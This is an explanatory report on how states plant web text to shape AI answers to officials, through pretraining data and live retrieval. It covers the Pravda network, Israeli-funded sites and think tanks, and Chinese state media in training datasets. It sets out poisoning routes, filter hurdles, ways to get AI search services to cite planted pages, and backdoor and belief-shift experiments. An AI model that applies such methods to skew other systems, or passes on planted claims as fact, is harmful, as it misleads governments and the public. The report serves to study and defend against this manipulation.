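# Planting text to change what AI systems tell governments

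## How can text planted on the web reach a government's briefing?

Planted text is text that someone publishes so that AI systems will learn from it or retrieve it. These systems are large language models, or models for short, which learn patterns from a very large body of writing and then produce text. Most people use a model through an AI assistant, a product that answers questions, often after searching the web. States and groups linked to them publish a great deal of news and commentary, some of which may be planted. The best-known suspected example is the Pravda network, a Russian-linked group of websites. An official who asks an assistant to summarise a foreign dispute can receive an answer shaped by planted text without seeing the page where that text appeared.

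Text on a web page can reach an AI assistant's answer by two routes. In the training route, a developer trains a model on material that includes the text, which changes the model itself. In the retrieval route, the assistant finds the text in a search when someone asks a question, and the model stays the same. Researchers have studied both routes using openly documented models and tests of public AI services, but there is almost no evidence from inside governments. The last steps, from an official's screen to a minister's desk, are therefore inferred.

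### How a model is made

Most leading developers keep their training data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, documented one of its models from start to finish in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The team began with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages and a major source of training data. Their copy held 252.6 billion pages collected up to 31 December 2024. Simple rules removed spam and adult sites, very short and very long pages, pages full of repetition and everything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates cut that to 9.7 billion. Software then sorted each page by topic and graded its quality, and the team left out weak pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. Web pages made up about three quarters of the final training text, and academic papers and computer code made up most of the rest.

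Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses this text. The model predicts the next fragment of a word, and the training software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model produces. This happens trillions of times. A claim on a web page changes the weights only slightly, if at all, and they contain no record of which page the claim came from.

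Post-training then turns the pretrained model into a helpful and safe assistant, using sample conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and tasks that a program can score. Many developers now add a stage in between, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as a shorter phase of training on more specialised material such as code, mathematics and sample instructions. An outsider may be able to reach pretraining by putting text on the web, but post-training is harder to reach because developers assemble its material more deliberately. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, still lists insiders and paid data labellers as possible ways in.

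### What retrieval adds

Retrieval means fetching documents when a user asks a question so that the model can use them in its answer. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence in public AI search. The service rewrites the user's question into search terms, and a web search returns candidate pages. A ranking program then scores the pages for relevance and credibility, and the model writes an answer from the best passages, with citations. This process doesn't change the model's weights, so if a page drops out of the search results, the model can't retrieve it for the next answer.

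### A false claim on the training route

In an invented case, a state wants to move grain traffic from the fictional port of Tarvona to a port of its own. It sets up a news site reporting that inspectors closed Tarvona's grain terminal over contaminated silos, though no inspection took place. In another country, an agriculture ministry official has to write a note on import routes, and the minister will get a one-page version.

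For the claim to enter a model's weights it has to survive a series of hurdles. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, write the chance of this as a product:

P(included) = P(placed on a page) × P(captured, once placed) × P(not filtered out, once captured)

They had in mind comments that an attacker leaves under other people's articles, where placement is uncertain. A state with its own site can always place its text, but the crawler, the program that collects pages, may never visit the site. Even if it does, the text may not be captured. Graf and colleagues found that text in automated advertisements is lost because the plain text that the developer extracts lacks the advertisement's main content.

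The developer then filters the text, and the Tarvona site may already be on a blocklist. The developers of TildeOpen, a multilingual model, blocked the addresses of Russian state-controlled media. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how they also sorted their Russian text into 200 topic clusters and discarded those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This method must discard honest reporting on those subjects too, and it might well let through a planted story about grain silos. Duplicate removal is a more general obstacle. If fifty sites carry the same Tarvona article, a pipeline like Olmo 3's keeps roughly one copy, so a campaign would have to reword each version. The pipeline can still discard the remaining text if it gets a low quality score.

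Even a planted page that passes every filter may have no effect on the model, because it is one of billions in the training data. If the model does learn the claim, post-training may weaken it. The official must also ask a question that leads the model to repeat the claim.

This route is slow. *Olmo 3* appeared in December 2025, but its Common Crawl text stopped eleven months earlier, so an article from the spring of 2025 could not have been included until a later model. The effect is also hard to undo. A developer who finds the Tarvona article after training can delete it from the dataset but not from the weights. Hershkovitz reviews methods for removing suspect parts of a model or making it "unlearn" chosen examples, and concludes that full retraining on verified clean data remains the most reliable remedy.

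Security researchers call it data poisoning when someone deliberately adds material to a model's training data to change its behaviour. Planted text that gets into training is one form. Some writers, including Hershkovitz, extend the term to retrieval. Much of the research concerns backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the question contains a certain trigger. For example, a backdoor could make a model produce nonsense whenever it sees a particular string of characters. A backdoor is of limited use against a ministry unless the trigger is something officials would type anyway, such as the name of the port.

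A belief shift changes which claims or sides a model favours across ordinary questions, without a trigger, which is closer to what a propagandist would want. Graf and colleagues tested for one by mixing text that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus, into the pretraining data of small models. They then swapped the names in a sentence and checked which version each model rated as more likely. The models shifted towards the rival that the planted text favoured. Later training on clean conversations removed much of the effect, and removed more of it in the larger models.

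### The same claim on the retrieval route

Here the Tarvona article only has to turn up when the official's assistant searches. To measure how quickly that can happen, Liu and colleagues made up a concept that had not appeared on the web and posted articles about it on public platforms. Eight of ten AI search services cited the articles within seven days. In a separate test, they paid a marketing firm $14 to promote a made-up research topic. The firm had posts up on five platforms within 28 minutes, and one service cited a post within the hour. They made only one such purchase, so the test doesn't show how often this would work.

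Where the text is published strongly affects whether AI services cite it. In a matched comparison, articles on platforms that the services already frequently cited showed up first every time, while a self-hosted blog went uncited for a week even after 40 posts. The invented state's brand-new news site might therefore fail at the ranking step. A copy on a popular blogging platform would have a better chance, and most of the 22 platforms that Liu and colleagues checked made it fairly easy to open an account and post.

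The claim can also fail to reach the answer after the search has found it, because a service may cite a page without using its content. Once the service Perplexity began citing the articles on the made-up concept, it cited them in 37 percent of its answers, but none of those answers contained the distinctive details the researchers had planted.

Competition from other text seems to matter too. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) uses its title term for searches for which little relevant material exists, or only bad material. Unreliable sources fill the results because nothing better outranks them. Searches about a minor port probably fall into this category. The measurements fit this idea only in part. After a service's first citation, planted details appeared in 32 percent of answers about the made-up concept, compared with 3.5 percent of answers on an opinion topic that people had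 already discussed widely. But they also appeared in only 4.7 percent of answers about a made-up product, which had no earlier coverage either. Perhaps a shopping question pulls in pages about competing products, but Liu and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

Whoever runs the search can block a site by its address without changing the model. That should work well against a dedicated propaganda site, but it works badly against a post on a large public platform, since blocking the platform would remove everything else on it. Even if the author or host deletes the page, its claims can keep appearing in answers for days. Liu and colleagues took down all their articles after eleven days, and the Chinese assistant Doubao was still citing the made-up concept four days later.

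### From the official's screen to the minister

The rest of the Tarvona story is an illustration. With retrieval, the official sees a citation and may drop the claim after opening it and finding an obscure news site. A claim that comes from the model's weights usually has no source to open. In either case, a colleague who knows the grain trade may object, or a cable from the embassy may contradict the claim. The minister's office then shortens the note, which could remove the terminal closure altogether, or remove only the words "according to one report" and leave the closure stated as fact.

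A hoax suggests that people do not always notice planted text. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up an eye condition called bixonimania. In early 2024 they posted two blog entries and two research papers about it, which included thanks to a colleague at the Starship Enterprise. By April, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were all describing the condition as real. The short interval suggests that the chatbots retrieved the text from the web rather than learned it in training, though outsiders cannot be sure. Some scientists then cited the papers, at least one of which included a statement that it was made up.

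Once people repeat a claim in respectable places, retrieval can feed into training. Hershkovitz points out that a temporary error becomes lasting when developers later train on contaminated material that a system had been retrieving. If the agriculture ministry published its note, the next crawler would find the claim about the Tarvona closure on a government website, and no blocklist of propaganda outlets would catch it.

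### False facts, tilted descriptions and changed recommendations

Planted text can affect an assistant's answer in three ways, which discussions often conflate even though each needs different evidence. The assistant may repeat a false claim, such as that inspectors closed the terminal. It may slant its description without stating anything false, by calling Tarvona "troubled", opening with complaints and leaving out that its traffic grew. Or it may change its recommendation and advise the ministry to sign with the rival port.

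The best evidence is for AI systems repeating false facts, as they did with the fake disease and the planted details that Liu and colleagues traced. Evidence for tilted answers comes from *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026), in which models answered questions on territorial disputes while retrieving from one country's state media. The answers moved towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and so meant for foreigners. The researchers chose what the models could retrieve, so the study doesn't show how often a live search would return such articles.

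There is much less evidence that planted text changes recommendations. Liu and colleagues asked the services for final recommendations and buying advice, but they counted citations and planted details, and they say they do not claim that anyone can reliably steer the advice. *Layer of Truth* (2025) reports that models given further pretraining on false text kept the false beliefs when researchers reworded the questions, but that these beliefs carried over only selectively to other tasks. So an assistant could repeat the claim about the terminal closure and still recommend Tarvona because it is cheaper. It could also recommend against Tarvona after reading a hundred slanted but accurate articles, and a fact-checker would find nothing to correct.

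### Why a shared model matters

A shared model is one underlying model that several governments use, directly or inside other products. Hershkovitz calls the danger "one-to-many" because agencies adapt public models for their own work, so a flaw introduced before they adapt a model can pass into all of their systems without anyone breaking into their networks. Hershkovitz bases this argument on how agencies build such systems, and also writes that poisoning of the training stages remains largely theoretical for models in use.

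The argument applies most strongly to the training route. If a ministry runs its assistant on a closed network without web search, the assistant cannot retrieve the Tarvona article, but it still carries whatever the model learned in pretraining. Sharing a model also makes it less useful to check an answer with someone else. Suppose the official, unsure about the terminal, asks a counterpart in a neighbouring country, who puts the question to a different product built on the same model. Matching answers would look like confirmation, but both could come from the same few web pages. The combined effect across many governments would depend on what each one asks and what else it reads.

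## Who plants text for AI systems, and how do we know what they intend?

Whether a text counts as planted depends on what its publisher intended, which publishers rarely state. Researchers infer the aim of the Pravda network, the case they discuss most, from how its websites look and behave. There is much better evidence for the aim of a campaign that Israel pays for. A contractor confirmed it to a newspaper, and a contract mentions GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT. All of this evidence comes from public websites, legal filings, company investigations and tests of public chatbots, not from inside a government that uses AI.

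### The Pravda network

VIGINUM, a French government agency that looks for foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024. Its report *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes 193 websites that shared infrastructure and had appeared in three waves. The oldest 147, dating from 2013 onward, mostly carried local news for places in Russia and Ukraine. Another 41 appeared in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, and addressed Russian speakers in Ukrainian towns. In June 2023, five more sites began publishing for readers in France, Germany, Poland, Spain and the English-speaking countries. Their addresses contained "pravda", Russian for "truth", and researchers call these five and their successors the Pravda network. It has no connection with the Russian news outlets of that name.

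The sites had no reporters, and software copied their content from pro-Russian Telegram channels, Russian news agencies such as TASS and RIA Novosti, and official websites. The five Pravda sites published 152,464 articles in under three months. The software also translated material for the foreign sites, but carelessly. One story called Catherine Colonna, the French foreign minister, "The Column". The language errors led VIGINUM to suspect that the operator was Russian or at least spoke Russian. In a second report two days later, the agency named TigerWeb, a web development company in Crimea.

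The network kept growing after it was exposed. Within weeks, the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) found that it had expanded across the EU. By June 2024 it had grown from five addresses to 59. *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, lists 182 addresses leading to 97 distinct sites. Many of the new sites covered countries in Africa, Asia and the Middle East, and a few focused on a language, an organisation such as NATO or a single leader such as Emmanuel Macron. A site about Syria opened shortly after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

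The same study is the origin of a widely quoted figure, 3.6 million articles a year. The researchers picked ten of the 97 sites at random, counted 2,134 articles over 48 hours and scaled up:

213.4 articles per site × 97 sites × 182.5 two-day periods ≈ 3.8 million a year

Their own total for each two-day period is slightly lower than this multiplication gives, which is why they write "more than 3.6 million". The American Sunlight Project used the more cautious "at least 3 million" in a press release. The estimate is rough. One Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the articles counted, so a sample without it could have produced a figure about half as large. But the researchers think the true rate is higher, because the sample missed the site about the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together. The figure also includes copies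 of the same story, which can appear on dozens of the sites, so the amount of distinct text is much smaller.

Hardly anyone reads most of what these sites publish. The American site was publishing about 1,700 articles a day in January 2025, but it had received only 955 visits in all of December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Sixty-seven of the sites linked to their own Telegram channels, which had a median of eight subscribers. The original five sites had more readers. VIGINUM counted an average of about 31,000 visits to each in November 2023, which is still few for a site that publishes hundreds of articles a day.

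*Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, which the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) published with the Finnish company CheckFirst in March 2025, counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. These links matter because developers commonly train models on Wikipedia. DFRLab's analysts suspect the links are part of a strategy, but their data don't show who added them, and some of the pattern suggests ordinary editors did. Nearly four fifths of the links were on the Russian and Ukrainian Wikipedias, and the site with the most links was an old portal for Crimean news. On the Ukrainian Wikipedia, the articles with such links included accounts of Russian military losses, which a Kremlin operation would seem unlikely to promote.

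The links on X are even weaker evidence. DFRLab and CheckFirst found links to the network in 153 Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to other people's posts. Most cited the network to debunk a claim. About 25 dealt with a single hoax, that Ukraine had secretly paid Hollywood stars such as Ben Stiller and Angelina Jolie.

### Did the network's operators have AI in mind?

The American Sunlight Project coined the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with text meant to shape what models say. It judged that the network's most likely audience was automated. Its researchers had no documents or testimony from the operators, and inferred this from how poorly the sites serve human readers. The sites have no search box, scrolling often fails, pictures and videos overlap, and the operators make little visible effort to win followers. Russian propagandists can build much better sites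 when they want human readers, as the polished website of the state broadcaster RT shows.

The researchers wrote only that the operators "may" have built the network for this purpose. They also gave two other motives that could apply at the same time. One is saturation, or putting enough copies online that the content reaches people and secondary sources such as Wikipedia. The other is to exploit the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe a claim they have seen several times, by repeating claims across many sites and accounts.

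They offer the network's timing as further evidence, since its first Pravda address dates from February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the 2022 sites, the first of which appeared in April, had nearly the same design and filled their pages in the same way. The operators were therefore publishing like this before ChatGPT existed. They may have adapted the network to AI later, and its rapid expansion in 2024 fits that idea better than its founding date does.

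A simpler possible explanation for the sites' poor quality is that their operators spent little on them. VIGINUM described the automation as having "a low degree of rigor". Operators who add a country by copying a template may not care whether the scrolling works. The Basque site carried nothing specific to Basque communities, which suggests neglect more than a plan to reach any audience, human or automated.

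Search ranking could explain much of the rest. VIGINUM listed search engine optimisation (getting pages to rank higher in search results) among the network's methods and did not mention AI. The French site did not appear among the first results for broad searches such as "France Ukraine", but in October 2023 it came top of Google for the narrow query "leader palestine syndicate". Ranking well on rare queries brings in a few human readers and also makes a page easier to find for any AI assistant that searches the web, especially in a data void. An operator who cared only about Google would do many of the same things as one who cared about assistants, so we can't tell from the optimisation which kind of operator runs the network.

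Another possible purpose is evading sanctions. Several Western governments restrict RT and Sputnik, and the same stories can get past a block at a new web address. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) gives this as a purpose of the reposting, along with reaching a wider audience. Evading sanctions would explain the copying and translation, but it explains less well the sites about Mali and Burkina Faso, whose governments are on good terms with Moscow.

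The operators may also be trying to meet an output target. Someone paid by the article, or by the number of countries covered, has a reason to publish thousands of copies even if few people read them. This would explain the volume without assuming that the operators meant to influence AI systems, but it is a guess, because nobody has published evidence of such a target for the Pravda network.

The closest thing to an admission comes from John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Russia and became a propagandist there. In January 2025 he told a meeting in Moscow that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported the remark that March. It shows that the idea was circulating among pro-Russian propagandists, but not why the Pravda network exists, because Dougan is not known to run the network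 and was speaking a year and a half after its first sites went live.

The network's sites often carry the same text word for word, and duplicate removal would discard nearly all such copies. This is evidence against a careful plan to reach training data. Duplicate removal will probably miss translated versions, but an English-only dataset like Olmo 3's would exclude most of those. The American Sunlight researchers acknowledged that outsiders did not know whether developers remove duplicates.

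It is therefore reasonable to suspect the Pravda network of LLM grooming, but the evidence falls well short of proof. A contract or internal messages could settle the question, as could signs that the operators test chatbots and adjust their articles to the answers. Intent matters less to people who use AI than to those who want to assign blame, because a crawler can collect a Pravda page for Common Crawl whatever its publisher intended.

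### A contract that mentions GPT

The clearest evidence of intent concerns Israel. In September 2025 Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign for most of its length, registered his company Clock Tower X as a foreign agent under the US law that requires people who do political work for foreign governments to disclose it. Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) quotes the company's $6 million contract to set up "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

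The clumsy phrase doesn't make clear which route the client had in mind. Axios took it to mean new material for models to train on. But the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war* reports that the contract also requires monthly search engine optimisation, which would help with retrieval. During the war with Iran, Parscale confirmed to the newspaper that he was using websites to influence search results and chatbots, including ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. He defended this as an ethical way to correct false Iranian claims and pointed out that his public filings disclose the work.

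The Examiner found eleven such sites, each with its own identity. Allyvia promotes the alliance with Israel as good for Americans, Justorium covers law, and Fact Signal presents itself as a fact-checker. All eleven carry a notice that Clock Tower X runs them on behalf of the State of Israel, but someone who gets a site's argument from an AI assistant may not see it. *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026), an article by the small outlet YAC News, reports that this happened in a test Drop Site News published in July 2026. When asked whether closer military cooperation with Israel benefits the United States, the AI search service Perplexity answered yes, with Allyvia as its top source, and gave no sign that a foreign government had paid for the site. The Examiner had earlier failed to get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of the eleven.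 These tests used only a handful of prompts on different services, too few to show how often AI systems cite the sites.

It is unclear how much Israel is spending on the AI part of the work. The Intercept (2026) found that Clock Tower X had received over $15 million through the advertising group Havas by May 2026. In June, Clock Tower X (2026) filed a new agreement that schedules payments of $4.5 million a month from April to October, or $31.5 million in total. The schedule labels every payment "Digital Advertising", and the filing describes a nationwide campaign against antisemitism without mentioning GPT. The original contract required at least 50 million advertising impressions a month, so conventional advertising may well account for most of the money.

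A second Israeli-funded effort looks much more like it was designed for machines, because it produced text faster than any human audience could read it. In August 2026 a new American think tank, the Hanover Institute, published 124 reports in nine days, or about fourteen a day. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel sought to game* (2026) put their combined length at more than 560,000 words, or about 4,500 words each. AI wrote them, according to Gault (2026), in *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*.

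Many of the titles are questions that a user might type, such as "Who Is the Aggressor in the Israel-Palestine Conflict?", an example from Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (2026). Such titles help with retrieval because they closely match a search for the same question. People type questions into ordinary search engines too, so the titles alone would leave the same doubt as the Pravda network's design. But Wullman's *124 reports in nine days* (2026), published by the Israeli news site ynet, reports that the institute used technology built to get content cited by ChatGPT and similar tools. Arab News' *How Israel is trying to shape what AI tells users about Gaza* (2026) also describes documents examined by Politico that point to an Israeli campaign aimed at least partly at what models absorb.

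These cases also show that planted text doesn't have to be secret or false. Parscale says his sites publish facts, and the sites disclose who pays for them. The text on them still counts as planted because he has said he wants chatbots to use it.

### False research institutes and borrowed news sites

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that very likely belonged to people in Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) says the accounts promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. The institute's website listed famous scholars, including Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama, and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere online, some under the wrong author's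 name. One, on migration policy, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science.

ChatGPT played a small part in this. The operators used it mainly to write social media posts that linked to the institute, and told it to hide any sign of their Russian origin. The posts got few views. One operator also repeatedly asked it for Russian-language summaries of what a dozen related Telegram channels had published, which suggests the operator had to report to a superior. Some of these operations may therefore be judged on output, though OpenAI does not draw this conclusion.

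OpenAI does not say that the operators wanted to change what AI systems tell people. The strongest hint that they did comes from Meta, which took down related activity on Facebook and Instagram. Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the operators had tried to place fabricated papers by invented authors on real academic hosting sites. Brandt works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and the institute's list included at least three of the council's current and former experts, who had never heard of the institute. Papers on an academic site are a good way to reach an AI assistant, as the invented eye condition bixonimania showed, but they can also impress journalists, and people were faking credentials long before chatbots. The institute has disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings in an unsigned statement.

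A second false institute was harder to spot because much of its research was real. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, from October 2026, covers a Russian operation in Latin America that ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora and India's relations with the region. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators recruited local people who, as far as OpenAI could tell, did honest research without knowing who employed them. The wider operation mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, and its operators also used ChatGPT to help make fake leaked documents. A filter for copied or machine-written text would flag little in the centre's own studies. Nothing in Antoniuk's account suggests that the operators were thinking about AI answers,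 so they may have wanted the centre only for its respectability.

The motive behind China's best-known network of false news sites is also unclear. In November 2024, Google's threat researchers gave the name Glassbridge to a group of Chinese marketing companies that run hundreds of websites posing as independent local news outlets, many of them republishing Chinese state media. By then, Google had kept more than a thousand such sites out of Google News and a related service. Marketing companies earn money by placing articles for clients, which is enough reason to publish in bulk. The text is state-coordinated, and AI developers may collect it, but Google's findings do not establish that anyone wrote it for AI systems.

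### Does anyone name government users as the target?

No contract, filing or public statement from these efforts identifies the intended audience as officials who use AI. Clock Tower X's 2025 contract requires that at least 80 percent of its content be "tailored to Gen Z audiences". Its June 2026 filing describes political activities, which legally include attempts to influence either officials or the public, but the description mentions only a nationwide campaign. The Russian institutes promoted themselves to general audiences on social media and Telegram. There is no sign that the operators of the Pravda sites about NATO and Macron expected NATO staff or the French president's advisers to read them.

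A campaign can reach officials without targeting them, because those who use a public AI assistant draw on the same web as everyone else. Some of this text also covers subjects that governments work on. A legislator's aide might plausibly ask the question in the Drop Site test, whether the United States gains from closer military cooperation with Israel, before a vote. The Burke Institute's country reports imitate the kind of analysis that a foreign ministry reads. Nobody has published a case in which an official received an answer based on any of these pages.

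## Has state-made text entered training data and changed models?

State-made text is in models' training data, and there is good evidence that it changes what models write. Almost all of this evidence concerns ordinary state media, mainly China's, written for human readers. For the Pravda network, researchers have shown only that its pages are now in a public archive where developers can collect them. The evidence comes from web archives, models that anyone can download and researchers' own questioning of commercial models, and none of it comes from inside a government.

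### State-made text in public archives

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) counted the pages of the network's English-language site in Common Crawl. The archive held 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab thinks this is probably because the crawler had started to rate the site as more valuable. The site also publishes a sitemap, a list of its pages that crawlers can follow, though many ordinary news sites do too.

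Each monthly release of Common Crawl contains about two billion pages, so 40,000 pages would be 0.002 percent of one release. DFRLab still predicts that this text will almost certainly skew later models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The audit did not test this prediction, but it could be right, because a few hundred pages may be a large share of the text on a narrow subject.

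China's state media has a much larger presence in Chinese-language data. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues started with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One held 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas. The team then looked for the same wording in the about 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl.

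They counted every five-word sequence in each document and compared two documents, A and B, with a standard measure called cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ AᵢBᵢ / (√Σ Aᵢ² × √Σ Bᵢ²)

Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the number of times sequence i appears in each document. The score is 0 if the documents share no five-word sequence and 1 if they use the same sequences in the same proportions. The team treated a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86 percent of the pairs involved copying, either between the two documents or from a common source, and the other judged that 95 percent did.

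In all, 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese text. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3 to 24 percent matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate.

*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' summary for general readers in Good Authority, describes state-produced news as 41 times more common in the dataset than Chinese-language Wikipedia. That figure counts matches to state media wording wherever they appear, but counts only pages on Wikipedia's own site. The team made a fairer comparison by searching for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, and found that state-coordinated text was about 12 times more common.

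Most of the matched documents share passages with a state article rather than reprinting it in full. Only 12.2 percent came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer, as well as a site for reading fiction. Waight and colleagues think this is mainly because standard official wording spreads across the Chinese web, even where nobody has ordered people to copy it. So a developer that left out every Chinese newspaper would probably still collect a lot of this wording.

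In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a dataset of state media from 136 countries. They extracted 118 million articles in 114 languages from FineWeb, a family of open training datasets also built from Common Crawl, and counted only pages on the outlets' own websites. State media supplied 0.2 percent of the Chinese pages and 1 percent of the Russian ones. The Chinese figure is about an eighth of the 1.64 percent that Waight and colleagues found. The two teams used different datasets and lists of sources, but state media text copied onto unrelated sites, which Li and colleagues did not count, could explain much of the gap.

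State media made up 0.36 percent of English pages in 2013 and 0.19 percent in 2025. The share of those state media pages from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 to 93 percent. Most of the rise came in 2016, when the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, and in 2024, when the number from independent public broadcasters fell several-fold. Li and colleagues attribute the 2024 drop to publishers blocking web crawlers. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, likewise reports that most major established news sites block AI companies' crawlers, while state media stays free to read.

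The 93 percent figure depends partly on how outlets are classified. Li and colleagues applied each outlet's 2025 classification to every earlier year, so Voice of America and the rest of the US Agency for Global Media count as controlled throughout. The database they used had classified that agency as independent until 2025. With the 2022 classifications, the controlled share rises from 33 to 82 percent.

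State outlets supply much more of the text in some smaller languages. The last column of this table is the product of two percentages that Li and colleagues published.

| Language | Pages from state media | Pages from controlled state media |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 5.8% |
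| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |

Independent public broadcasters supply all the state media pages in Norwegian and Māori, so a high share does not necessarily mean propaganda. Controlled outlets supply about a tenth of the Uyghur pages. That figure is harder to interpret because some of those pages may come from the US agency's Radio Free Asia, which has published in Uyghur, rather than from China.

### What models can recite

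Outsiders can rarely check directly whether an archived page was in a model's training data, so researchers test for memorisation. They give the model the opening words of a text and check whether it reproduces the words that follow. If it reproduces a long and unusual passage, its training data almost certainly contained that passage or a copy. Failure to reproduce a passage is much weaker evidence that it was absent, because models can recite only a small part of what they trained on. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-J, a small older model, can recite about 1 percent of its training data. The rate rises with model size and with how often a text appears in the data.

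DFRLab ran such tests on the version of Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B without post-training. One test used an RT article from January 2023 that promoted a false Kremlin story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. Given the opening, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. It had clearly learned the article's wording, but DFRLab does not report asking it whether the story was true. A model could reproduce the article and still reject its claim when a user asks about it.

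The result was different for Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence operation. Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages from its site Reliable Russian News during 2023, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of the site's text. DFRLab concludes that archiving alone does not get text into a model. That is likely, since Meta filters its data before training. But the model may have trained on some of these pages without memorising them.

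Glassbridge, the network of false news sites run by Chinese marketing companies, mostly failed at an earlier stage. Its pages load their articles with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run it. DFRLab found no article text in the several archived pages it spot-checked. The sites also carry paid press releases, which load without JavaScript, and the model recited one almost word for word. In it, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN promoted a documentary about the Iraq War, timed for President Biden's 2023 Summit for Democracy. The commercial service PR Newswire also carried the release, so the model may have learned it there.

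None of these tests can show whether Pravda text has affected a model. Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, almost a year before Common Crawl began to archive many pages from the English Pravda site. DFRLab used Llama 3.1 because few developers release such a large model without post-training. Olmo 3's web text runs to the end of 2024, so it could have included only the start of that increase. The audit shows that Pravda text is now available to developers, but not that it has changed any model's output.

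To test commercial models, Waight and colleagues picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text, and 1,000 phrases typical of the other text. They gave each model the first ten words and compared its continuation with the real one:

distance = single-character changes needed to turn one into the other / length of the longer one

The researchers counted a phrase as memorised if the distance was below 0.4. Three versions of GPT and two of Claude had each memorised between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases.

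Official Chinese is full of set phrases, so a model might complete one by guessing. The researchers checked this by looking up how each opening continued in a large sample of web text. The state phrases were harder to guess, since only 6 percent of their openings had a single continuation in the sample, compared with 44 percent of the ordinary openings. The models could also recite some short passages picked at random from widely printed scripted articles. Still, many of the twenty-word phrases are political slogans, which a model could have learned from a speech or a school's website as easily as from a newspaper.

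The team later repeated the test on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the paper's companion website, reports higher rates for newer and larger models. Changes in method may account for some of the increase. The newer models could write up to 256 tokens (words or fragments of words) instead of 64. Because the researchers now searched for the phrase anywhere in the output, longer outputs gave more chances of a match. Only the newer models were told to continue the text without comment. These changes matter less when comparing phrases within one model, where the state phrases still had the higher rate.

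### Training a model on state news

Memorisation shows that a model has met a text, but not that the text has influenced its answers. To test that, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an older and much smaller Meta model that had seen little Chinese. They trained separate copies on three kinds of Chinese text:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- articles from state-controlled newspapers that it had not scripted, matched to the first group by topic, year and length
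- general web pages, without any that closely resembled state-coordinated media

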